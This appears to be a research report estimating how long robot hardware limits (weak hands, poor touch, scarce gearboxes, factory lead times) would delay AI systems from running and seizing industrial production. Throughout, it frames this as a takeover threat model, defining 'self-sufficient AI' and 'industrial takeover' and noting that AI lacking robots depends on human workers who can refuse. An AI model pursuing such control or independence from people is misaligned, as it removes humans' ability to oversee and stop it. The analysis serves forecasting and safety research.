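# Would robot hardware delay an AI-driven industrial takeover, and for how long?

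## What would an AI need machines for, and where could the delay come from?

AI runs on computers, which depend on a large physical economy of mines, power stations and chip plants, and on the people who operate and repair them. Some researchers expect that once AI can do human cognitive work, it will soon run this economy through robots, with few people or none. An AI with its own aims could then take control of production and keep it. Others, including several robotics engineers, reply that robots are too weak, too fragile or too few, and that this would delay the shift to robots by years or decades. The length of the delay affects when an AI takeover could happen, because an AI without its own machines must rely on human workers, who can refuse.

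Suppose an AI that can do any remote job exists tomorrow, and its owners put it in charge of a steelworks, a chip plant and a power grid. From the first day, it could take over most of the work done on computers, including placing orders, scheduling, producing engineering drawings, diagnosing faults and adjusting the settings of any networked machine. It could not reline a furnace, change a failed pump or climb a pole to replace a cable. The three sites also depend on supplies from other industries, and people work at every stage of those supply chains. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts on how fast an automated economy could grow, traces what each product requires: steel needs iron ore, coal and electricity; machinery needs steel, electronics and plastics; and a new factory needs concrete, steel and machinery.

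Some of the work also has to be done on site. Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026) is a conversation between Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Lee points out that if production needs a resource from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do the small part of the job that the machines there cannot. Chip plants also depend on thousands of workers in Taiwan who know which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong, and much of that knowledge is in no textbook. Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Even if Cotra is right about the knowledge, a person or a machine would still have to do the physical work.

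Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an AI could use robots for physical work, since a system able to do every remote job, including those that require spatial reasoning and real-time control, has the skills to operate machinery. He adds that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. But Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that present-day robots would still fail at many human tasks, even if an AI had flawless simulations and the best possible learning method, because the robots' hands are weak and have few touch sensors.

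### Four milestones

In this report, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do remotely, at a competitive cost. Binder's definition is close to this, but some others are broader. OpenAI's, which Cotra quotes in a January 2026 essay on AI milestones, refers to "most economically valuable work", and a good deal of valuable work is manual. Limiting the definition to remote work leaves robots out, which makes it possible to ask how long after AGI they would arrive.

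An industrial explosion is very fast growth of physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes machines in many factories that make parts for one another and can reproduce only as a group, so no single robot needs to be able to copy itself.

Self-sufficient AI is Cotra's term for AI that controls enough machines to maintain and expand itself if all people were gone. With something like today's technology, it would need robots to repair the power supply and the buildings around the chips. It would also need to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants. AI systems would have to be doing this work already, not just be able to do it. If they could run every power plant but people still did the maintenance, the AI population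 might fail soon after the people were gone.

An industrial takeover means AI systems gaining effective control of the production of energy, materials, machines and chips without human consent. They could control production without doing the physical work themselves, since people might go on doing it under orders.

| Milestone | Could people still do much of the physical work? | Could people still be in charge? |
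|---|---|---|
| AGI | Yes | Yes |
| Industrial explosion | No | Yes |
| Self-sufficient AI | Yes, but production could go on without them | Yes |
| Industrial takeover | Yes | No |

Writers on the subject do not always distinguish taking control from being able to survive without people. Coefficient Giving, in a 2026 note on robotics as a neglected area of AI safety, credits Cotra with the view that any durable takeover requires self-sufficiency. Cotra's essay makes the narrower claim that AI systems would need self-sufficiency before killing everyone, or they would not survive either. The same essay calls it plausible that AI could securely control the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

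### The parts of a robot

The Chinese company Aitu builds robots for garment factories. One of their jobs is to separate a single piece of fabric and lay it out for sewing, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). Roughly speaking, the robot locates the fabric with cameras, which are among its sensors. Its controller (the computer and its software) then chooses a path for the arm and sends commands to the motors.

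An electric motor spins fast but produces little turning force, or torque. Between the motor and the joint there is usually a reducer, a gearbox that reduces speed and increases torque. A 100-to-1 reducer, for example, slows a motor running at 3,000 revolutions per minute to 30 at the joint and multiplies its torque by 100, minus losses to friction. The motor and reducer together form an actuator, a device that turns energy into motion. Sensors measure the joint's angle, and the controller uses the measurements to correct the movement as it happens. If the robot has to move around, a battery supplies the power.

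The hand must then grip the fabric with the right force, which Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, compares to picking up tofu. Hands differ more from robot to robot than any other part. The simplest common type has two parallel fingers that move together and apart, a design that the roboticist Rodney Brooks dates to the mid-1960s. Tesla's current Optimus robot has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study by Denain and Rivière (2026) for the research group Epoch AI. Each added direction of movement brings more bulk, cost, power consumption and components that can break, according to a Financial Times column, *AI does not mean the robots are coming*.

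These parts go together in several ways:

- A fixed industrial arm stays in one place, so it can be heavy and needs no battery. Most such arms repeat a programmed motion. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, mention an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. A few now choose their own movements, such as Amazon's Vulcan, which picks goods of many kinds from storage but works in a zone without people.
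- A wheeled manipulator is an arm on a mobile base. It can go where the floor is flat. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers by itself, though an employee must first bring it to the right spot.
- A humanoid has a torso, two arms and often two legs, so it can use the stairs, doors and tools that people use. In exchange it has to carry its own battery, and a two-legged one has to keep its balance.

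Much of industry may never need humanoid robots. In AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation*, Eric Drexler argues that even someone who doubts human-level robots will be practical in large numbers can expect factories to need far less labour, because AI could design specialised machines, many of them with a single motion. Binder likewise expects self-driving excavators and cranes alongside robot arms. The weaknesses of humanoids would therefore hold back the takeover only where work cannot be rearranged around simpler machines. Such rearrangement is hard in Lee's examples of poles and crawl spaces, at least until someone rebuilds the network that runs through them.

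### Three kinds of delay

Delay, from here on, runs from the arrival of AGI unless a sentence gives another starting point. It can arise in three ways.

Design delay is time lost because nobody yet knows which machines to build or how to make them reliable. For example, Inference Magazine describes three artificial skin projects funded by ARIA, a British government research agency. One group has a material that conducts electricity in proportion to the force on it, a second measures force from voltage changes across a conducting surface, and a third uses changes in magnetic fields. An AI could suggest how to space the sensors and route the wires, but it is harder to learn from a simulation whether the skin would survive a month of intense use. If the simulation is not good enough, somebody has to make the skin and test it until it wears out.

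Build-out delay is the time lost when people know which machines they need but too few exist. Planetary reducers, a type of gearbox for joints that carry heavy loads, are an example. Denain and Rivière put world output at about 3 million a year, and the fairly simple humanoid in their parts list needs six. Engineers know how to make these gearboxes, but a company that wanted to build tens of millions of humanoids next year could not get enough gearboxes to do it.

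Construction lag is the time between spending resources on a factory or power plant and its first output. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production, and Denain and Rivière report that comparable projects outside China typically take two years or more. Construction lag is part of build-out delay, but extra spending affects it differently from the delay as a whole. An investor who builds twenty factories at once can get twenty times the output, but the first robot will be finished no sooner.

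Much of the disagreement between the two camps comes from confusing design delays with build-out delays. Binder writes that hardware "is not the bottleneck", which denies a long design delay, but the same essay grants a build-out delay because the factories and machines for full automation do not yet exist. It also allows for construction lags. The Inference Magazine article is almost entirely about design. Denain and Rivière assume that robots can already do most manual tasks and ask how quickly factories could produce them. Lee expects problems with both design and build-out. A reader's comment under the Inference Magazine article quotes a blog post that combines the two, saying that after superintelligence arrives, there "simply aren't enough robots and the hardware isn't good enough". An AI that could copy a good design quickly would solve the shortage of robots but not the problem of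 hardware quality.

The starting points also differ. Denain and Rivière start counting from a leap in what robots can do, while Lee's discussion of mass production starts from a working prototype with all the physical abilities of a person. If that prototype arrives some years after AGI, those years should be added to Lee's figure. If robot makers build it before AGI, as they are trying to do, there may be no design delay to add.

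### Where the dispute came from

Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, argued for a fast build-out in a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He expected AI systems to improve their own software first, because a software gain reaches every existing chip at once, and then to turn to equipment that computers can already operate, such as cars and industrial robots. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that existing robots might not be dexterous enough. Shulman conceded that robots were few and that hands were probably the scarcest part. But he said manufacturers made hands in small runs partly because no software could use them well, and better software would change that.

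Shulman also argued that the car industry could address the shortage by converting its plants to make robots, much as American industry converted to making weapons in the Second World War. The car industry made over 60 million vehicles a year, compared with hundreds of thousands of industrial robots produced. In the meantime, untrained workers could do the physical work, wearing a headset and a smartphone so that an AI could watch through the camera and direct each movement.

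Forethought, a research organisation, turned this into a sequence in a May 2025 note that it labelled as rough. AI-directed human labour comes first, then fully autonomous robot factories, then machines at very small scales. Forethought also gave reasons for physical automation to trail cognitive automation. Data on physical tasks is expensive to collect, and while a trained AI system can run in millions of copies straight away, each copy of even a perfect robot has to be built in a factory. So the proponents also expected a lag, but thought it would be short by historical standards.

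The engineers who reply dispute the premise that intelligence is what robots lack. Brooks writes that manipulating objects was very hard for Heinrich Ernst in 1961 and has been hard for every robotics researcher since. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a "100,000-year data gap" in two papers that The Robot Report summarises. He says this shortage of training data will keep robots from gaining real-world skills as fast as chatbots gained language. His objection concerns the robot's controller, though, and an AGI might not need that data, whereas the Financial Times column and Inference Magazine raise objections about the robot's body.

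### Software agents and robots in late 2026

Binder wrote in August 2026 that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code and that AI systems had begun to produce original proofs of long-standing open problems in mathematics. No robot has a comparable record in manual work. Rivière and Denain surveyed the field in February 2026 and found robots in commercial use for navigation tasks (delivery, inspection, warehouse haulage) and for simple picking in controlled settings. Most other handling and assembly remained in the laboratory. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, and few demonstrations showed them applying a skill to new objects or in new rooms.

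Factory trials since then fit that picture, except in some cases on speed. Xinhua reported in July that a robot tapped holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds each, compared with about 18 for a worker. Aitu claimed a 97 percent success rate at separating one type of fabric for one product. A month earlier, a reporter from the Qianjiang Evening News (钱江晚报, 2026), a Chinese newspaper, saw an Aitu prototype take ten seconds to bring a piece of cloth to the table, and the company's chief executive put its efficiency at 20 to 30 percent of a worker's. Lou told Xinhua that humanoids do single processes well but are "unable to run an entire production flow without human involvement".

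Public videos are a poor guide to what robots can do. Black (2026) notes in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* that robots doing backflips are usually controlled remotely by a person or running a fixed program. Still, control is improving quickly. The investment firm Activant Capital reports that GEN-1, a robot model released by Generalist AI in April 2026, averaged 99 percent success over several dexterous tasks, up from 64 percent for its November 2025 predecessor. That gain came from the model and its training, so it is little evidence of how long the motors and fingers would last in a steelworks.

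## Are robots held back by their controllers or by their bodies?

When a robot fails to fold a shirt, its fingers may be too crude for the cloth, or its controller may not use them well enough. The cause affects the length of the design delay, because an AGI could take over as the controller fairly soon after it arrived, whereas somebody would have to design and build better fingers. Cotra and Lee disagree about this in their conversation. Cotra leans towards thinking that today's humanoids have "bad brains" rather than bad bodies, as she thinks self-driving cars did. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he thinks robot bodies fall far short of human ones in dexterity and durability.

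### The teleoperation argument

Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely, can test a robot's body separately from its controller. Suppose an operator in a headset loads a dishwasher using a robot in another room. The operator senses the plates only through the robot's cameras and other sensors, and moves them only with its motors. If the operator succeeds, the sensors provide enough information and the motors enough strength and precision. A program that received the same signals and chose commands as well as the operator would also succeed. So if no program can yet load the dishwasher, the robot lacks only a good enough controller, at least for that task.

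In a strong version of the argument, a contributor to the online question thread *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* imagines a program that is cheap to run and can operate a robot exactly as well as an ordinary person with the same sensors and hours of practice. The contributor expects that making robots would then be so profitable that billions of them would exist within a few years. A commenter on the Inference Magazine article applies the argument to superintelligence. The commenter argues that people learn to operate an unfamiliar robot in hours rather than years, so an AI that could not do substantially better would hardly amount to an intelligence explosion. On this view, the AI could pilot the robots itself without waiting for research on robot learning.

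People have long done skilled work through remote-controlled machines. Binder notes that operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Operators have also built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles and performed surgery from a console. Binder also cites a Wall Street Journal trial of NEO, a $20,000 humanoid made by 1X. A remote operator in a virtual-reality headset used it to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from the fridge and fold laundry. Another operator cooked a steak dinner with an early version.

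The industrial cases are better evidence of skill, but they come from places where no person could be present, so the customers would put up with high costs and slow work. Subsea engineers also use fittings that suit a machine's grip. The household cases are closer to ordinary conditions and show less skill. Binder describes the work as slow and clumsy, and he has seen nothing heavy or forceful in it, such as digging or using power tools. Such work is also missing from the recordings of teleoperated robots that laboratories make for training data, and he cannot tell how much this reflects a real limit rather than researchers' interests. The public videos are also choreographed, so a viewer cannot tell how often the robot failed in rehearsal.

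A remote operator may fail at a task, such as holding a screw, that the robot's body could do with better operating equipment. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, the roboticist Benjie Holson writes that standard equipment does not pass on the forces at the robot's wrists or anything its fingers touch, and gives little control over the fingers beyond opening and closing the hand. From the videos he had seen in 2025, he guessed that robots were accurate to within one to three centimetres, and he blamed the operating equipment for this more than the programs that learned from it. Robot bodies can therefore do at least the tasks people have managed by remote control, and perhaps many more. Binder adds that poor software has held back the bodies too, since nobody gains by building a strong general-purpose robot that no program can use.

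The lower bound covers only what a robot body can do once. Loading one dishwasher doesn't prove that the joints would survive the thousandth, and the argument doesn't establish what the work would cost. Several replies in the question thread raise similar objections. One contributor understood affordable robots to be fragile, slow and expensive to maintain, and another thinks the real obstacle is that people remain much cheaper than robots for many jobs. In a further reply, a contributor argues that fairly cheap hardware could do all sorts of tasks well with perfect software, but that engineers have to compensate for today's software with better sensors, custom grippers and tightly controlled workspaces. If so, robot bodies are expensive partly because the software that controls them is poor.

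### What learned controllers can do

Most of the programs that now control robot hands and grippers are based on RT-2, a design that Google announced in July 2023. As Lee (2026) explains in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Google took a language model that could already interpret images and trained it to answer with movements instead of words. The prompt contained an instruction and a picture from the robot's camera. The model replied with a string of numbers that set the gripper's next position, its angle and how far it should open. The robot then moved a few inches and sent a new picture, repeating the cycle perhaps dozens of times to pick up one can from a counter.

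Google's vision-language-action model learned from internet data and from more than 130,000 examples that workers recorded by teleoperating 13 robots over 17 months. When researchers told the robot to move a can to Taylor Swift, it moved the can towards her photograph, although she appeared nowhere in the robot data. Holson points out that a controller that learns by imitation can do no better than the people it copies, who were working without touch or force feedback. Its performance is therefore also a lower bound on what the body can do.

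Several of Google's roboticists left to found Physical Intelligence, an American start-up whose controllers have the best-documented results. Its April 2026 model can learn from bad examples as well as good ones. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) explains that training on an unlabelled mix of careful and sloppy recordings would have taught the model a mediocre average of the two. So the company labelled the recordings with the robot's speed, a quality score from one to five and any mistakes, and added images of how the scene should look a moment later. In use, the operator asks for a fast, high-quality performance with no mistakes, and the model draws on what it learned from recordings with those labels.

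π0.7 operated an espresso machine, folded laundry, took out a rubbish bag and peeled vegetables without further training for each job. In the test most relevant to the teleoperation argument, Ai and colleagues had it fold a T-shirt on a robot for which it had no laundry data. It did about as well as expert operators making their first attempts through the same robot, though the operators would presumably have improved with practice. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), the robot was a pair of industrial arms, and the model had learned folding only on much smaller, hobby-grade ones. The model could also cook a sweet potato in an unfamiliar air fryer, but a person had to talk it through the steps.

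Holson had tried to find tasks that would defeat this approach. In September 2025 he published 15 of them in five groups, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task, and filmed himself doing them. They included getting through a self-closing door, spreading peanut butter and peeling an orange. The robot had to work by itself, in an uncut video, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. He expected the hardest tasks to be solved in a year or a year and a half. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months.

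Physical Intelligence's own account, *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), shows how much of the robots' success came from the controller. Staff adapted an existing model to each task, in most cases with less than nine hours of new recordings, and the robots succeeded in 52 percent of attempts on average. With the same hardware and the same kind of task training, an ordinary vision-and-language model that had no earlier robot experience never completed a task. The robots had simple grippers and no force sensors. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do, and he cut his estimate of when home robots might arrive from at least 15 years away to at least six.

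The robot's body did limit it on two of the gold-medal tasks. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it could not peel an orange without a metal tool. Neither limit looks fundamental. Physical Intelligence planned to fix the sleeve problem in its next gripper, and a brief April item from GMT8 Press, *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026), reports that a Chinese company's robot had since peeled an orange with its hands alone. The key task was also easier than Holson had intended, because the robot picked the key up from a table. He had wanted it to turn the key round within one hand, and he left that version of the task open.

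For the next round, Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, chose several tasks that need speed or force as well as care, including catching an egg and hammering a nail flush with the wood. He described robots then as having "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer". In August 2026, Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reported that humanoids had broken sprint records but still struggled with practical tasks such as driving nails. At a competition in China that month, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, nearly a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. According to OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026), staff then carried almost all the robot runners away on stretchers. The robots' legs were powerful enough for a short burst, but the race gives no reason to think they could keep that up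 for a working day.

Reliability is the weakest part of robots' record. A robot that succeeds half the time is useful for little beyond demonstrations. The best figures come from work with simple, uniform items. Rivière and Denain describe a robot from the company DYNA that folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months, with 99 percent of them acceptable. On more varied work, people still have to step in. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that a laundry robot in a real business ran by itself 92 percent of the time, and that a warehouse robot packed 165 items an hour. At that pace, even a 99 percent success rate would mean a failure roughly every 36 minutes. Lee cites self-driving cars as a warning. Ten years ago, Waymo's software handled about 99 percent of cases correctly, and forecasters found it very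 hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent.

Progress comes task by task. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) describes how the company's partners record demonstrations, train the model, try it on the robot, and use its failures to choose what to record next. One partner runs a wheel loader in Utah with nobody in the cab. Another took four days to get a robot to smooth the rough edges off parts for the same kind of robot. But Holson estimates that each step towards working in more varied conditions takes about ten times as much data. A different table, different lighting or a different sock might make a trained robot fail.

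A human operator using the same robot would hardly notice the new table, which suggests that most of these failures come from the controller and that an AGI as adaptable as a person would avoid many of them. It is less clear whether AGI would be able to use that adaptability in robots from the start. The blogger ameliakmichael says that robotics laboratories mostly train their own models on their own data, starting from small language models that already understand instructions well enough. A better chatbot therefore seldom leads directly to a better robot, although the same blogger thinks the leading general models might yet overtake the specialised ones. The largest models are also too slow to correct a finger's grip from moment to moment. Binder doubts that this is a hard limit. A large model could leave fast movements to a small one, much as present systems do.

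Epoch AI estimated that in August 2025 the largest robot models were trained with about 1 percent as much computing power as the largest AI models of any kind. It estimated the training computation of 26 models that had handled real objects, fitted a trend to the largest ones, and compared it with the trend for the largest AI models overall. The gap is wider for training specific to robots, because the 1 percent figure includes the training of any language model on which a robot model was built. Epoch put the largest effort devoted specifically to robots at about 10²³ calculations, or one five-thousandth of the 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4.

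Many of the strongest robot models come from companies that also train far larger systems, so Epoch doubts that a lack of computing power explains the gap. It points instead to the shortage of robot data, and perhaps to the limits of the hardware. If the data shortage eased, companies could immediately use much more computing power to train robot models, and control might improve quickly. However, Epoch's figures are more than a year old and leave out models whose training compute it could not estimate, such as Google's Gemini Robotics.

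### Binder's inventory of tasks

Tasks involving laundry and oranges are a small sample of physical work, and machines that only had to build more machines would need to do neither. In 2026 Binder listed the jobs that an economy without human labour would have to fill. He started from the US input-output tables, the government's accounts of what each industry buys from every other. He kept today's production methods but replaced the workers with robots and chips at an estimated cost, then calculated what an economy that reproduced itself this way would contain. It consisted mostly of construction, machinery, electrical equipment, computers and other heavy industry. It had no waiters, doctors, teachers or lawyers, because machines do not need them to multiply, and no scientists, because he assumed that the necessary designs already exist.

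Binder then broke the remaining occupations into tasks with O*NET, a US government database that lists the activities in each job. He weighted each activity by the number of people who perform it and sorted the activities by what it would take to automate them. By that weighting, just over half could be automated without a body. The last three rows of the table come from multiplying manual work's 33 percent share of the total by his split of that work (half in factories, 32 percent in the field, 18 percent in repair).

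| Kind of task | Share of the labour | What could replace the person, according to Binder |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible to do remotely | about 53% | An AGI on a computer |
| Operating a vehicle or machine | 6% | Sensors on the machine and an AI at the controls |
| Looking, measuring and judging | 8% | Fixed instruments, or a small mobile robot that carries them |
| Manual work in factories | about 16.5% | Robot arms, simple manipulators and specialised machines |
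| Manual work in the field, including construction | about 10.5% | Heavy mobile machines with arms and exchangeable tools |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | about 6% | Roughly humanoid robots |

Machines already in use support the machine-operation and perception rows. Rivière and Denain report that Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of self-driving trucks in remote mines, and that a $29,000 drone can inspect the inside of boilers and mine shafts by itself. Neither machine has to grip anything. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

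In factories, Binder expects an AGI to get far more out of the robot arms that companies already own. Engineers now have to plan every motion in advance, which can cost several times as much as the arm. An AI that could see the parts and work out the motions would remove most of that expense. It could also handle the one case in a thousand that goes wrong. Many jobs that seem to need fingers already have a machine for the skilled part. An automatic screwdriver, for instance, can detect a crossed thread from the resistance it meets, so the person beside it only feeds in and positions the work. The main exception is wiring. Machines can cut, strip and crimp cables, but none can lay out a car's complete set, because cables bend unpredictably and nearly every set is different.

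Control software is still far from using everything factory robots' bodies can do. At the time of Rivière and Denain's survey, no robot had tried to connect the cables inside a computer case, and the closest any had come to assembling flat-pack furniture was holding the planks while a person drove the screws. However, the battery maker CATL claimed 99 percent reliability for humanoids that plug flexible connectors into battery packs. These findings don't contradict Binder, who assumes that an AGI controls the robots, but his claim about factory work still rests on the arms' potential rather than on observed performance.

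The inventory has the least evidence for field work. Binder argues that construction is already heavily mechanised and that the remaining manual steps, such as joining buried pipes or bolting steel beams, are coarse enough for a machine to do. No general construction robot is on sale, which he attributes to the lack of a controller that could run one. For the hardware, he suggests a small demolition machine with arms, or a boom lift with arms in place of the basket. He concedes that he has not graded every task from "already demonstrated" to "truly hard", which would be the rigorous method.

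Repair is only about 6 percent of the labour but includes much of the hardest work. Each breakdown is different, and the faulty part may be in a cramped space behind other equipment. An AGI could by definition diagnose the fault, since that is mental work, but the robot's body still has to reach the part and remove it. Binder is least sure that robots can handle stiff cables, jobs that need a hard push in an awkward place, and above all connectors they can feel but not see. His main solution is to avoid such work. A factory can assemble and test a whole power room before delivery, and a robot on site can swap out a failed module and send it to a workbench elsewhere for repair. New plants could have cable routes and fittings designed for robots. In old plants, some equipment would be scrapped and people would still do some jobs.

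Binder guesses that a few percent of the tasks would be impossible to automate with today's machines, and that a larger share would be possible only awkwardly. The guess depends on how he sorted the activities, which took judgment, since "inspect equipment" could mean glancing at a gauge or climbing into a tank. He also weighted activities by how many people do them rather than by how long they spend on them, so ten minutes of paperwork could count as much as an afternoon of work under a machine. Errors in the sorting or weighting could shift several percentage points between the remote and manual rows, but they would be unlikely to change the broader finding that much less than half of heavy industry's tasks require manual work.

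### The last few percent

Lee's objection about the mine in Chile does not depend on the exact percentages. Even if people did only 1 percent of the work at each site, the economy has so many sites that it would still need many people. He therefore expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job, hire a person for the rest and expand production using both. A simple robot bolted to the floor, with a worker who brings it boxes of parts, would often be cheaper than a humanoid that fetches its own. Robots could then spread widely without bringing the number of people needed close to zero.

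Binder replies that the people whom machines displace from other tasks could do the remaining ones. Suppose machines take over all but one in 20 of the tasks a workforce now does. Each unit of output then needs only a twentieth as much human labour, so the same workforce could support 20 times the output. In general, if people must still do a share *s* of the work, output can grow by a factor of 1/*s* before workers run short, so Lee's 1 percent would allow hundredfold growth. Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, and Binder expects that by then engineers would probably have automated the last tasks too.

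The calculation assumes that people can spend all their time on the tasks that machines cannot do, which may not hold at Lee's scattered sites. At a remote mine, for example, the leftover work might add up to one full-time job but arise unpredictably, at any hour and in several places. The owner might have to keep four people on hand, each busy a quarter of the time. If the whole economy were like that mine, the limit would fall to a quarter of 1/*s*, and with one task in 20 left to people, production could grow fivefold instead of twentyfold. Nobody has measured how much of the leftover work is like this. Lee's point lowers the limit on growth with human help, but fivefold growth in physical production would still be enormous.

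The ceiling could also rise over time. Binder expects workers from outside industry to join the pool under the kind of AI direction Shulman described, so the person at the mine would not need to be a specialist. Another contributor to the question thread on hardware and software thinks the difficulty comes from how employers bundle tasks into jobs. No robot could replace a caretaker, but separate machines might mop the floor, change the light bulbs and stack the chairs. Lee allows that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people rebuilt the world's machines, perhaps with bigger knobs, though old mines and cable routes would probably be rebuilt last.

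Even if Binder's arithmetic is exactly right, it applies only if people are willing to work. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Lee thinks an AI could use cameras and earpieces to direct a society of workers a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he doubts the workers would accept this.

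## How much do weak hands and poor touch limit what robots can do?

Many of the jobs left to people would be done by hand, such as pushing in a connector behind a cabinet. Robot hands are weaker than human hands and have far less sense of touch. An AGI controlling a robot could not make its fingers stronger, but it might make up for some of the missing touch by watching them, as people with numb hands learn to do.

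### What touch does for a human hand

When someone picks up a glass of water, they can see where to put their hand but not how hard their fingers are pressing. Nerves in the fingertips respond when the skin meets the glass, and others throughout the hand respond to the faint vibration when the glass leaves the table. People normally grip an object only 10 to 40 percent harder than they need to stop it slipping. This avoids tiring the hand or crushing the object, but leaves little margin for a wet patch. If the object starts to slip, their grip tightens about 74 milliseconds later. A deliberate response to a touch on the fingers takes roughly twice as long, so the correction must be automatic.

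A slip can start under one part of the fingertip while the rest still holds. *High-resolution imaging of skin deformation* (Delhaye et al.) found, by recording from nerve fibres in human fingertips, that the fibres respond to the small compressions of the skin that accompany slipping. The hand can therefore react before a camera could see much movement.

About 17,000 touch-sensitive nerve fibres serve the palm side of one human hand. Corniani and Saal (2020), in *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body*, trace this number to a 1979 study by Roland Johansson and Åke Vallbo. Writers on robotics often give it as the number of touch receptors, but a single fibre can branch to dozens of receptors. About 43 percent of the fibres respond to quick movements of the skin, 25 percent mainly to pressure, 19 percent to stretching and up to 13 percent to vibration. Corniani and Saal's densities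 for the end of a finger add up to nearly 250 fibres per square centimetre.

### Brooks's argument

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks makes the fullest case that poor touch will hold robots back. He starts from the main selling point of humanoids, that they will take over human jobs without anyone rearranging the work. To do that, they would have to handle objects as well as people do.

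Brooks then argues that machines learned to recognise speech, label images and write text from data that people had already put into a useful form, rather than working everything out from raw data, as the usual account has it. Speech systems, for example, first cut the sound into overlapping slices perhaps 25 milliseconds long and divide each slice into frequency bands. These methods grew out of work on telephone networks, where engineers had to find out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Similarly, cameras and writing had long stored images and language in forms that people could understand later. Nobody has developed a comparable technology to record a touch, store it and play it back.

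Robot makers therefore train their machines on the data they can collect, which contains little about touch. In 2025 Figure and Tesla were both turning to videos of people doing chores, which show where the fingers go but not how hard they press. Recordings of teleoperated robots add little, since the operators feel almost nothing through the equipment. Brooks also suspects that the robots are learning the wrong kind of skill. Most controllers learn to choose each movement from what the sensors detect at that moment, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. In an interview with The Robot Report, Ken Goldberg also named dexterity as the biggest obstacle and did not expect humanoids to overcome their limits within ten years.

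Other roboticists agree that the data is missing. Scott Kuindersma, who recently left the robot maker Boston Dynamics, says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that videos and human demonstrations lack many of the signals robots need to control force intelligently. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, accepts that the lab's models basically learn to move from one pose to the next, but says her team has been surprised by how much they can do without any other sensing.

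It is less certain that robots will fail without this data. Brooks acknowledges that language models became fluent without experiencing the things words refer to, although he and almost everyone else had thought they would need to. He also cited Holson's 15 household tasks as examples of what a humanoid would have to do, and Physical Intelligence's robots have since done most of them without force sensors. Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that almost every task took the robots four to ten times as long as a person. It also reports that no robot was known to have completed any of Holson's harder set more than seven months after Holson published it.

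Robots move slowly partly to cope without touch. Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, compares this in Quanta Magazine to moving a chair with a car. If the driver creeps forward, the chair ends up where the driver wants it, and the force hardly matters. A robot arm is heavy and stiff, so at human speed a small error in position can break whatever the hand is holding.

A slow robot is still useful to a factory owner. One that works at a quarter of human speed but runs day and night would do about as much in a week as a person does in 42 hours, if it seldom stopped for charging or repairs. When a reader raised this point, Brooks answered that his argument was not about speed. He doubts that current methods can teach robots the tasks at all.

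Better recordings might change that. Agrawal's group has built a device in which a robot hand sits about ten centimetres from the operator's own and copies its movements. Touch sensors in the robot's fingers record each contact, and the operator feels some resistance at the joints. Brooks considers this a real advance over video, but still far from capturing everything a human hand senses. His argument is therefore strongest against companies that rely on ordinary cameras alone. It is weaker evidence that the limit is permanent, or that an AGI would need thousands of recordings to use a touch sensor.

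### Artificial skin and mechanical fingers

Engineers have several ways to give a robot some sense of touch:

| Kind of sensor | What it measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Resistive | Pressure, from the change in a material's electrical resistance when something squeezes it | Many sensing points need many connections, and readings can lag behind the force |
| Magnetic | Pressure and sideways force, from the movement of small magnets in a soft layer | Motors and steel parts nearby can disturb the magnetic field |
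| Camera-based | The shape of the contact and the sliding of the surface, from images of a soft pad seen from behind | The camera needs room inside the finger, and the pad wears |
| Motor current | The total force at a joint | It does not show where the contact is, and friction in the gears can hide light touches |

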